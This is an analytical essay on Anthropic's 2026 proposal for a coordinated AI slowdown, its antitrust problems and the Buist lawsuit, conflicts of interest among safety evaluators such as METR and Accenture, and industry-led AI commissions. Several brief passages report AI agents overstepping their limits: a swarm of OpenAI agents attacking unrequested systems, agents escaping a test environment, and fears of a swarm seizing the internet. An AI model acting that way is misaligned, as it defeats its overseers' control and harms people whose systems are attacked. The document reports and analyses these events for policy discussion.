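In September 2026 Dario Amodei asked Anthropic's main competitors to join Anthropic in improving models more slowly. A safety law usually costs a developer money, but an agreement to slow down could save it a lot. Under American antitrust law, competitors who agree to compete less are normally considered a cartel, so Amodei also asked the government to waive part of that law.

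### Amodei's plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

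Amodei's plan has three steps, which can overlap. First, each developer would let outside evaluators work inside the company, which Anthropic promised to do even if its competitors did not. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Companies would keep training models but take longer to make each one safe. Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, but he now believed that an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

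On 30 November, six weeks after the leak of Anthropic's draft federal bill, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlined a law that would include a speed limit on self-improvement. Part of this limit would be a waiting period before a developer could use a new model for AI research. Anthropic adopted a short waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model to make future AI more capable.

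Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the offer hopelessly inadequate. He assumed for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would follow the start of full self-improvement, in which case the waits would add up to 84 days. The offer also restricts only research, so Anthropic could sell the new model from the first day.

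### How slowing down can raise profits

Suppose two companies compete for a market worth 100. Each spends 40 on better models, and because the models are equally good, each company takes in 50 and keeps 10. Now suppose both agree to spend only 10. Their models are worse than they would have been but still equally good, so each company still takes in 50 but now keeps 40. Each company's profit has quadrupled, and customers pay the same prices for worse products.

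The companies gain 30 each whether their models are harmless or catastrophic. A company that believes in the danger has an extra reason to sign the agreement, but one that thinks the danger is a myth would sign too, so the public learns very little from a company's signature. An agreement would be more informative if it took away the extra profit, for instance by making each company spend the 30 it saved on safety research that outsiders could check, which would leave each with 10, as before.

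The example assumes that customers buy as much as ever and that no third company takes advantage of the slowdown. Even if sales fell, the agreement would pay better than racing as long as each company took in more than 20, so the pair's combined sales could drop from 100 to 40 before racing paid as well. Real developers might have less room for lost sales, because their investors bought shares expecting rapid growth.

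Amodei presented it as a merit of coordinated pacing that developers would get time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Critics saw this as a warning sign. When Anthropic raised the idea of a pause in June, the blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) called it "pretty convenient" for a company whose billions in revenue would continue while its competitors stood still. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race. The leader gains most from an equal slowdown because it keeps its lead while spending less.

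Karpf's *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale of Anthropic's shares. This is weaker evidence, because a company can list its shares and still train models slowly.

### Safety talks and the antitrust waiver

Amodei wanted the government to mediate between the companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Sam Altman backed the call to slow down on the day it appeared. He then said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work on safety. A day later, Chris Lehane confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

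Altman was probably right about some kinds of work. Companies can warn each other about a security flaw without restricting competition, but agreeing on when to release their next models does restrict it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration* (Felstead, 2025) identifies limits on output, the division of markets and the exchange of information as the main antitrust risks of cooperation on safety. A waiver for conversations would cover only the exchange of information, so it would not by itself permit the limits on progress in Amodei's second step.

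*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill. The Trump administration was hostile. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. But either one could end the race, so someone who believed that racing was dangerous would want both, as would someone who only wanted to save money.

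Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies' request as a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which is much broader than Amodei's waiver for conversations. In business slang, a moat is anything that keeps competitors out. The administration's accusation doesn't fit a voluntary agreement among the leading companies very well, since outsiders could use the time to catch up. It would fit better if the government later imposed the same limits on everyone.

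### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in northern California (*Buist v. Anthropic*). According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs allege that the four companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. They say this makes subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

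The plaintiffs ask the court to stop the alleged agreement and to award three times their losses in damages. If a slowdown reduced the value of a subscription by $2 a month, 10 million subscribers would lose $240 million in a year, and the companies would owe them $720 million. Even a company with honest motives might avoid useful cooperation because of that risk.

The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the favourable replies from Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis as acceptance. They cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. They do not allege that the companies' fears are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if powerful companies controlled safety through private agreements.

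To win, the subscribers will have to prove that the companies agreed to slow down. Public praise for an essay is weaker evidence of an agreement than a shared schedule of delayed releases would be. Six days also left little time for anyone's subscription to lose value. No ruling has been reported. The subscribers object to the companies making the decision themselves, but not to their asking Congress for regulation or an exemption, as Fortune reported.

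### The engineers who said competition was unsafe

The companies could not easily defend a slowdown by proving that it made the public safer. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade its members to compete on price, so a customer had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee. The ban protected engineers' fees, but the society defended it by arguing that price competition would tempt engineers to cut corners and that the public would end up with dangerous buildings.

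The Court ruled against the society without deciding whether cheap engineering was dangerous. Judges assess many agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", considering whether an agreement helps or harms competition. The society argued that competition itself did harm. The Court held that the rule of reason does not allow this argument, because Congress had already chosen competition when it passed the Sherman Act. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that an exception for dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute". An industry that thinks it needs less competition has to ask Congress for an exemption.

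An agreement to train models slowly because racing is dangerous looks very much like the engineers' ban. Joint research on how to test models looks different because it leaves each company free to compete. The Court's approach also spares judges from having to decide how dangerous self-improving AI is. They would do this badly, and they would have to rely largely on evidence from the companies that would profit from the agreement.

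### What the antitrust experts recommended

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to a panel of antitrust experts in November. Its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes seven anonymous answers, so it is not a survey of the profession. Most respondents opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from regulators would help.

One expert warned of a "long history" of industries using safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. In 1969, for example, the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay the controls, and the companies settled without admitting it. Another expert cited the engineers' case and objected to regulators weighing lost competition against safety at all, since they might then have to weigh it against every other social goal too. A third thought developers had already shown that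 they would not protect the public, and preferred that government regulate models before they came into use.

The Justice Department could give guidance in a business review letter, telling companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported in July that the department and the FTC were already updating their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that the main harm from unclear rules is hard to see, because it consists of joint projects that companies never start. The lawyer Evan Miller thinks antitrust law already allows the companies to do more joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

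### Who would set the pace

Companies could slow down under an antitrust exemption, under regulators' guidance, under a government order, or individually. Who decides and who gains depends on the route.

| Route | Who sets the pace | Who gains financially | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption from Congress | The companies, within the terms of the exemption | The companies that sign | Outsiders may not be able to tell a safety agreement from a cartel |
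| Regulators' guidance | Each company, with cooperation limited to what regulators accept | Companies that share the cost of safety research | Customers can still sue, and an agreement on speed may remain illegal |
| Limits set by government | Congress or an agency | Developers that save on the race, especially the leaders | Companies will lobby over the limits |
| Slowing alone | One company | Its competitors | The danger may continue elsewhere |

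Government limits would answer the complaint that nobody chose these companies to decide how fast AI should develop, but they would not remove the conflict of interest. If a law capped each company's spending at 10 in the earlier example, each would still keep 40. But legislators could tax the extra profit or require the companies to spend it on safety, and they could raise the cap if the danger turned out to be exaggerated. The public could do neither under a private agreement. By November Amodei was asking for a law with speed limits, which counts against the suspicion that he wanted the companies to control the pace.

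### The case against stopping alone

Advocates of a joint slowdown reply that no company can safely stop by itself, and the example supports them. If one company cuts its spending to 10 while the other keeps spending 40 and wins 90 of the 100 in sales, the faster company makes a profit of 50 and the slower one makes none. The public may not be any safer either, particularly if the more careful company was the one that slowed down.

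An agreement would need enforcement. With the same figures, once both companies have promised to spend 10, either could raise its profit from 40 to 50 by secretly racing. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* notes that the huge computing infrastructure behind frontier models makes a slowdown hard to monitor or enforce.

Companies can still pause on their own for short periods. OpenAI paused training in September 2026 after its agents escaped from a secure test environment, and resumed in October. A market leader can withstand a pause of days, but this is little evidence that OpenAI could survive a pause of a year.

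The argument also applies to countries. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that this rivalry is instead a reason for the United States to pause as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making advanced AI safe would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so even a perfectly honest agreement among American companies would not provide enough time.

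If no company can stop alone, there is a good case for limits that bind all of them. This does not mean the companies should write the limits, and a voluntary agreement would leave out any developer that refused to sign.

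## Safety evaluators and the donors who fund them

Rules for AI developers are of little use unless somebody checks that the developers follow them. Third-party evaluators usually do this by testing a developer's models or reviewing its safety practices. They are supposed to have no stake in the result, but many depend on the AI industry for money, staff or access.

### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

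In July 2024, California's legislature was considering SB 1047. One of the bill's three co-sponsors was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, whose director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded the company Gray Swan. Gray Swan launched publicly on 16 July. Three days later, Pirate Wires (2024), a technology news site, reported that the company's compliance tools seemed well suited to producing the audit data the bill would require.

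The reporter, Sanjana Friedman, wrote that this could be a significant conflict of interest. It was one, because the bill could have brought Gray Swan customers. Her evidence did not show bias or bad faith. For more than a year before Gray Swan launched, the center had been warning that AI could cause human extinction, so Hendrycks evidently believed in the danger before he had a product to sell.

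Gray Swan replied that it was not, and would not become, "an AI compliance auditing company", and that its business did not depend on the bill. This promise gave little assurance by itself, because a start-up can change its business. But the company also announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake to avoid even the appearance of a conflict, and he stayed on as an unpaid adviser.

Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill, valued Hendrycks's shares at about $20 million. The value of shares in a newly launched start-up is uncertain, but if that figure is right and the bill would have raised it by a quarter, Hendrycks gave up $20 million to protect the reputation of a bill that could have earned him $5 million. Someone who cared only about money would have kept the shares and dropped the bill. The divestment is therefore evidence that he wanted the law for other reasons,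 though it does not show that the law was good.

Hendrycks's sale of his stake in Gray Swan did not end the argument. Astral Codex Ten called his accusers "trolls" and said he had gained a reputation for being incorruptible, a description to which at least one reader objected. Fortune (2024) repeated the accusation in November, after the veto, and also reported that he had divested. Hendrycks had still owned the stake while his center was promoting the bill, and he would have been in a stronger position if he had given it up before the center started that work. But many opponents had never cared much about his shares. The investor Marc Andreessen and others said the bill would stifle innovation, an objection they could have made whoever had drafted it.

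### What METR can see and publish

Anthropic's ties to METR, its best-known evaluator, are harder to remove than Hendrycks's conflict of interest, which he could end by giving up one asset. METR is a nonprofit that studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. For years it worked with developers only informally. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, an earlier online post, describes pilot evaluations for which companies gave METR some non-public access and computing credits.

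In October 2026 Anthropic went much further and gave a METR team "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues.

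METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic has given up the right to veto them. Anthropic can still require METR to redact information in narrow categories defined in advance, such as customer data, confidential legal advice and details of model architecture. METR may describe the redactions in general terms and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it does not reveal what they cover.

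A report that METR published three weeks later shows how much a company can withhold without a veto. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report, not just the narrow categories it had described in October, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

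Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A company might delete such information to protect its lead or because it sincerely feared a faster race. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it added a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers cannot tell whether another evaluator would have interpreted it differently, so they have to trust METR's judgement.

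METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold by then. In May, METR (2026) had published two versions of its review of an earlier risk report because it expected Anthropic to change the report. An appendix listed the differences between the versions, so readers could see how the expected changes had affected METR's opinion.

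### Who can end the arrangement

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks. The newsletter writer SE Gyges attacked this comparison in September, when Dario Amodei first made it. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) points out that bank examiners work for the government and that a bank cannot opt out of their supervision. Gyges argues that Anthropic could take back any authority METR has, and that METR's staff know Anthropic can send them away if they "don't play nice".

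Gyges is right that METR can warn the public about a danger but cannot order Anthropic to fix it. Anthropic made the commitment unilaterally, and it had already withdrawn another safety promise in February. Expelling METR after a critical report would probably bring Anthropic terrible publicity, which gives METR some protection, but less against a quieter response, such as reducing its access a little at each renewal.

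He also thinks METR is too small for the job. It has told the press it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Six embedded researchers can investigate a few questions thoroughly, but they cannot watch everything in a company of that size. If they find no problem in an area, they may not have had time to look there.

### Accenture and direct payment

In September, Anthropic announced the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture's staff will attack Anthropic's newest models to find weaknesses, assess whether the models are aligned and test their safeguards. Anthropic will pay for this work directly, although it said in the same announcement that the money should come from pooled or government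 sources and that neither existed yet.

Even if Anthropic paid the full billion dollars as fees over five years, Accenture would receive $200 million a year, about 0.3% of its annual revenue of about $70 billion. By that measure, Accenture depends less on Anthropic than a small evaluator with one big client would. But the managers who run the project could lose most of their business if Anthropic cancelled it, and they will probably have more influence over the reports than Accenture's shareholders do.

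Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If its evaluators found a flaw serious enough to take a Claude model off the market, Accenture's own programmers might have to stop using it. The arrangement is hard to reconcile with the standard Anthropic set out in October, under which an evaluator should own no shares in the company it evaluates and not depend on it financially or operationally.

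Under pooled funding, developers would pay into a common fund and somebody else would choose and pay the evaluators. In an experiment in India, a similar change, combined with other reforms, made pollution auditors more honest. Anthropic deserves some credit for admitting that its arrangement is second best. But it could have put its own $1 billion into a fund under independent trustees without waiting for the government or its competitors. Its best excuse is that such a fund takes time to set up, and it wanted evaluators to start work immediately.

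### From a donor's shares to an evaluator's budget

METR does not take money from AI companies. It relies on donations, apart from a small contract with the European AI Office. But it accepts large numbers of free tokens, the units in which developers sell the use of their models. Gyges objects that tokens are worth money. When METR evaluates a model, free tokens are like the sample a food inspector takes from a factory, since METR cannot test a model without using it. But METR also uses free tokens for general research and engineering, which saves it money it would otherwise have to raise.

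METR's rules on donations have become stricter. In an older, undated appeal for funds, it said it would take gifts from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. It admitted that it was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". METR now says on its donation page that it cannot accept gifts made by frontier developers' employees or at their direction.

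This rule covers employees but not investors. In May 2021 Anthropic announced its first large funding round, of $124 million. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the round, and other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. All three also give money to AI safety. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, give through their foundation, Good Ventures, the main funder of Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Tallinn is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences. METR lists Schmidt Sciences and donors who follow the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendations among its supporters.

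METR's budget therefore comes partly from people who have invested in a company it evaluates. The 2021 announcement shows only that they bought shares, and they may have sold some since. Outsiders would find it hard to know, because individuals, unlike American foundations, do not have to list their investments in public tax returns. A listed company has to disclose its directors' holdings and name anyone who owns more than 5% of its voting shares. At the $1.5 trillion valuation given in KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, 5% of Anthropic is worth $75 billion, so a donor could own tens of billions of dollars' worth of shares without appearing in the company's filings.

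Coefficient Giving's grants are easier to trace. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, lists five from March 2025 to October 2026, totaling about $34.6 million, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Redwood Research, one of the two groups that OpenAI brought in after the Hugging Face incident, has a $36 million grant, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Friedman reported that the Center for AI Safety had received about $10 million by 2024.

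METR does not name Coefficient Giving among its supporters, but Gyges traces $10 million of METR's recent funding to a programme at RAND, a research institute, that Coefficient Giving had funded. He suspects Coefficient Giving always meant the money to reach METR, but admits he cannot prove it. RAND also had an ordinary reason to fund METR, because the two were already partners. In 2024 a group of donors gave about $38 million to their joint project on testing AI for dangerous capabilities, including about $17 million for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024).

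A donor's shares can affect an evaluator even if the donor never mentions them. Suppose a donor has $12.5 billion, including $10 billion in one developer's shares. The donor gives away 5% of the total each year, or $625 million, and $10 million of that goes to an evaluator. If the shares lose half their value, the donor's wealth falls to $7.5 billion and annual giving falls to $375 million. If every grant shrinks in proportion, the evaluator loses $4 million a year. The evaluator therefore has a financial incentive to avoid lowering the share price, but the incentive is weak for any single report because a report will very rarely halve the price.

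The fear of offending a funder could have a stronger effect. Hendrycks, whose center organised the MisAnthropic Statement against Anthropic, has claimed that safety groups were afraid of losing their funding if they criticised the company. He may know this first-hand, since Open Philanthropy funded his center, but he has also advised Anthropic's competitor xAI. The claim is hard to check because a group that kept quiet out of fear would have the same reason to deny it. Better evidence would be a comparison of what Coefficient's grantees and similar groups without its money have said about Anthropic, or a record of whether grantees that criticised the company kept their grants.

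Donors' money could also bias an evaluator against a developer. If Redwood's funders still own shares in Anthropic, they could profit from a damaging report about OpenAI. No evidence suggests that this has influenced Redwood's work, but critics who only check whether evaluators are too lenient would miss this kind of bias.

These ties are likely to grow. Stan reports that Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI listed their shares. Anthropic has since listed its shares. It has pledged 5% of them to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of theirs. A founder who moves shares into a charity can no longer get rich from them, but the charity's budget will still depend on the share price until it sells them.

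### Friends, spouses and future employers

Gyges's most serious objection concerns social ties rather than financial ones. He quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people she audited would normally count as conflicted. Gyges thinks that by this standard METR would probably have to recuse itself from the evaluation.

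*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR's spokesperson said Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. That is a fair answer about the board seat, but the public cannot tell whether he was already discussing the position during the investigation.

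People also move between funders, evaluators and developers. An Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith 2025) describes its author's move from leading a research team at the funder to helping design the character of Anthropic's models. None of these moves is improper, but an evaluator who sees several colleagues take jobs at a developer knows that she might want one too.

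Many of these people belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated AI as a major danger. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that the movement has become too close to AI companies and that others should take the lead. The essay appeared in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks also writes for.

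Defenders reply that the field has always been small and that people who have worked for frontier developers are well suited to evaluating their models. METR made a similar point in its older appeal, saying it had to hire people who might otherwise work for those developers and was competing with their rising salaries. An evaluator with no connection to the industry might not recognise a misleading test result. This is a good reason to employ some people with connections, but not to have a researcher evaluate the company where her friends work when a colleague without friends there could do it. An organisation of 35 people may have no such colleague, but that is a stronger reason to fund more evaluators than to ignore the ties.

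The critics of existing evaluators also have interests. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the established groups too close to the leading companies. Yet the White House also prefers to let the industry police itself, which would leave even more of the work to people with a stake in the result. Eric Syphard of the defence contractor Booz Allen told Curi that many evaluations focus on performance and leave out critical elements, such as how often models create software vulnerabilities. He may be right, but Booz Allen sells AI evaluations and could win customers from the groups whose work he criticised.

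Social ties should lower trust in an evaluator's reassurance much more than trust in her criticism. Suppose an evaluator with no ties would report low risk for 90% of safe developers and 20% of dangerous ones, and a friendly evaluator would for 95% and 50%. A reader who thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer is safe should raise this to about 82% after a reassuring report from the evaluator with no ties, but only to about 66% after one from the friendly evaluator. An alarming report should lower it to about 11% if it comes from the evaluator with no ties and about 9% if it comes from the friendly one.

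The figures are invented, but the same reasoning can be applied to METR's work on Anthropic. METR's view that the models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold deserves almost full weight, because friendship with Anthropic would have made METR less likely to reach it. Its agreement that the risk was low deserves somewhat less weight, particularly since METR published it two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading.

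### The AEF-1 standard and its gaps

Evaluators have tried to write rules for their own independence. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, produced AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation and includes a checklist. METR has used the checklist, including for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of the risk of rogue AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

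The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman criticised the forum in two blog posts. In the first, published in November 2026, he argued that billionaires, their foundations and the movement of staff tie its members to the AI industry. The second, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), examined the wording of AEF-1. He complained that AEF-1 ignores the existing research on conflicts of interest and runs to about 19 pages, while the policy that medical journal editors use is about a page long.

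To show the gaps in the checklist, Bak-Coleman imagined a man who helps found an AI developer, gives his shares to his sister, and leaves to start an evaluation organisation. Their father has invested in the developer, and his charity funds the new organisation. While the man is evaluating the developer, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. He writes a favourable report and takes the job. According to Bak-Coleman, none of the checklist's specific questions would reveal any of this.

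AEF-1 contains a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts of interest, though not necessarily to remove them. A conscientious evaluator would therefore report all such conflicts, but a less scrupulous one could answer every specific question truthfully without mentioning any of them.

The checklist's clearest gap concerns employment. It covers only whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor, and omits jobs they have just left, past consulting and offers they are considering. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman found that one member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic before its stock listing had been in talks with the company about a job. The checklist answer was still "No", correctly, because the talks were not employment. He links to the disclosures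 in METR's own report, so METR evidently disclosed more than the checklist required. This speaks well of METR, but the standard should require such disclosures rather than rely on evaluators' goodwill.

Another evaluator in the Frontier Risk Report had recently left OpenAI, one of the four companies in the study. Bak-Coleman says the report's checklist does not mention this.

AEF-1 also forbids a developer from controlling its evaluator but, in Bak-Coleman's reading, does not clearly forbid a competitor from doing so. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire, an AI research company, as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still owns the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. Two American heart associations are stricter with the experts who write their medical guidelines. An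 expert with ties to a company whose product competes with the one being considered may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

The table sets each tie beside AEF-1's treatment of it, as Bak-Coleman describes it, and a remedy that could reduce it.

| Tie | AEF-1's treatment | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Payment by the developer | Forbids financial control by the developer | Pooled or government funding |
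| A competitor's shares in the evaluator | Requires disclosure | Sale of the shares, or a different evaluator |
| Donors' shares in AI companies | Lets them go undisclosed | Disclosure by donors, or a wider range of funders |
| Friends and relatives | General duty to disclose, with gaps in the specific questions | Recusal of the people concerned |
| Past or future jobs | Asks only about simultaneous employment | Disclosure for several years back, and a waiting period before taking a job |
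| Hope of future access | No effective provision | A legal right of access |

The forum could close most of these gaps by adding a few questions to its checklist. Asking about job talks, for example, would not make it harder for small organisations to find staff. Questions about donors would be more awkward, because a small evaluator may not know what its donors own and may be afraid to ask. The large foundations could solve this by publishing their main donors' holdings in AI companies.

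Any evaluator that gets access by a company's invitation has a reason to want to be invited again, and no checklist can remove that incentive. Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, told Curi that the companies' voluntary transparency was good but rested only on "their goodwill". Even under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would depend on the developer to hire it again.

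## Government AI commissions led by people from the industry

A government can give its experts a legal right of access, so that they do not depend on a company's invitation. But it still has to find people who understand frontier AI, and most such people have worked for the industry, invested in it or received grants from its investors. American, British and European officials have handled this problem in different ways since 2018.

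| | US National Security Commission on AI (2018–2021) | UK Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) | EU Code of Practice (2024–2025) | US Super Intelligence Force (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the members | Congress chose 12 of 15, and two cabinet secretaries chose the rest | Ministers chose the chair | The European Commission's AI Office chose 13 chairs and vice-chairs | President Trump |
| Rules on interests | Federal conflict-of-interest law | A code of conduct, and an agreement between the chair and his department | Chairs had to be independent of developers | Federal conflict-of-interest law, which exempts the vice-president |
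| What the public could see | Members' names, but not their financial disclosures | A promise of divestment in June 2023, and details in October 2024 | Chairs' names and successive drafts | Members' names, and the financial reports that senior officials must file |
| Main work | Advice to spend much more on AI | Testing of frontier models | Commitments on safety, transparency and copyright | Coordination of federal AI policy |

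### Eric Schmidt's investments

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence advised Congress and the president on AI, defence and competition with China. Its chairman, Eric Schmidt, sat on the board of Google's parent company, Alphabet, until June 2019 and owned billions of dollars of its shares. Four other members worked for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, all of which sell cloud computing.

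CNBC reported in October 2022 that Schmidt and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he chaired the commission. Within five months of his appointment, he had invested his own money in Beacon, a logistics start-up that uses AI. Venture funds that he partly financed made most of the other investments, so he may not have chosen them himself. PYMNTS's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Emerges as Leader on AI Policy* gives a similar figure of at least 57 companies.

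CNBC found no sign that Schmidt had broken any ethics rule, and his spokesperson said he had followed them all. Senator Elizabeth Warren reminded the Defense Secretary in a letter (Warren (2022)) that the department had to check its advisers' interests against federal conflict-of-interest law. That law only bars officials from working on a "particular matter" that would directly and predictably affect their own finances. A contract with one company is a particular matter, but advice to spend more on AI in general usually is not, because it affects so many different people. The law would have stopped Schmidt from helping to award $10 million to a start-up he owned, but not from recommending billions for the whole field.

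This distinction makes some sense, because nearly everyone has a stake in broad policy, and a commission on farming that excluded all farmers would be a poor one. But the distinction also makes disclosure more important, since the law leaves the audience to decide how much to discount the advice.

Legislators and voters had to judge Schmidt's advice without knowing what he owned, because the government let ethics officers read his financial disclosure form but kept it from the public. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group that sued the commission for its records, learned only that the form ran to 38 pages. Such forms usually have no more than a dozen, according to EPIC (2021). Federal law generally keeps part-time advisers' forms confidential, so officials did nothing unusual by withholding it. John Pelissero, a scholar of government ethics quoted by the Markkula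 Center for Applied Ethics, thinks advisers should disclose any present or future financial interest related to their recommendations.

### Whether Schmidt's interests changed the advice

In its final report in March 2021, the commission urged the government to raise its spending on non-defence AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026. It also wanted a national computing service for university researchers, which the commissioners' employers could expect to help supply. Schmidt stood to gain too. Senator Warren's office (2022) pointed to several companies in his portfolio that had won Pentagon contracts worth millions of dollars. He also had ties to Rebellion Defense, a start-up that sells AI systems to the Pentagon.

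These facts show an interest, but there is little evidence of bias. Congress had asked the commission how to advance American AI, and almost any panel with that task would have proposed more funding. Some of the advice also ran against the members' interests. The commission called for tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment to China, which cost American technology companies sales. The Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry* found that Schmidt's private foundation had put $17 million into an investment tied to Chinese AI in 2019. The project, a campaign group, presents this as hypocrisy. It is weak evidence that money influenced his warnings about China, because the investment gave him a small reason to soften them.

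The conflict of interest is more likely to have affected what the commission left out. A panel with so many technology executives had little reason to ask whether the government should restrict commercial AI or make its developers liable for harm. For some medical panels, researchers can compare the votes of members with and without conflicts of interest, but the commission published a joint report, so outsiders cannot tell who kept a subject off the agenda.

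Schmidt has argued that outsiders are not competent to set the rules. "There's no way a non-industry person can understand what's possible," he said in May 2023, according to Fortune (2023). He preferred an agreement among the leading companies to early regulation. The membership of his own commission is good evidence against his claim about outsiders. It included a university president, a scientist from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and Jason Matheny, who ran a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University. Matheny had no AI investments and could have led the commission, with Schmidt called as a witness. He was not free of ties either, since his centre depended heavily on Open Philanthropy.

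With a different chairman, the commission would have lost more influence than knowledge. Emails that EPIC obtained show how close Schmidt was to members of Congress, and according to EPIC, the commission boasted that many of its recommendations had affected legislation almost immediately.

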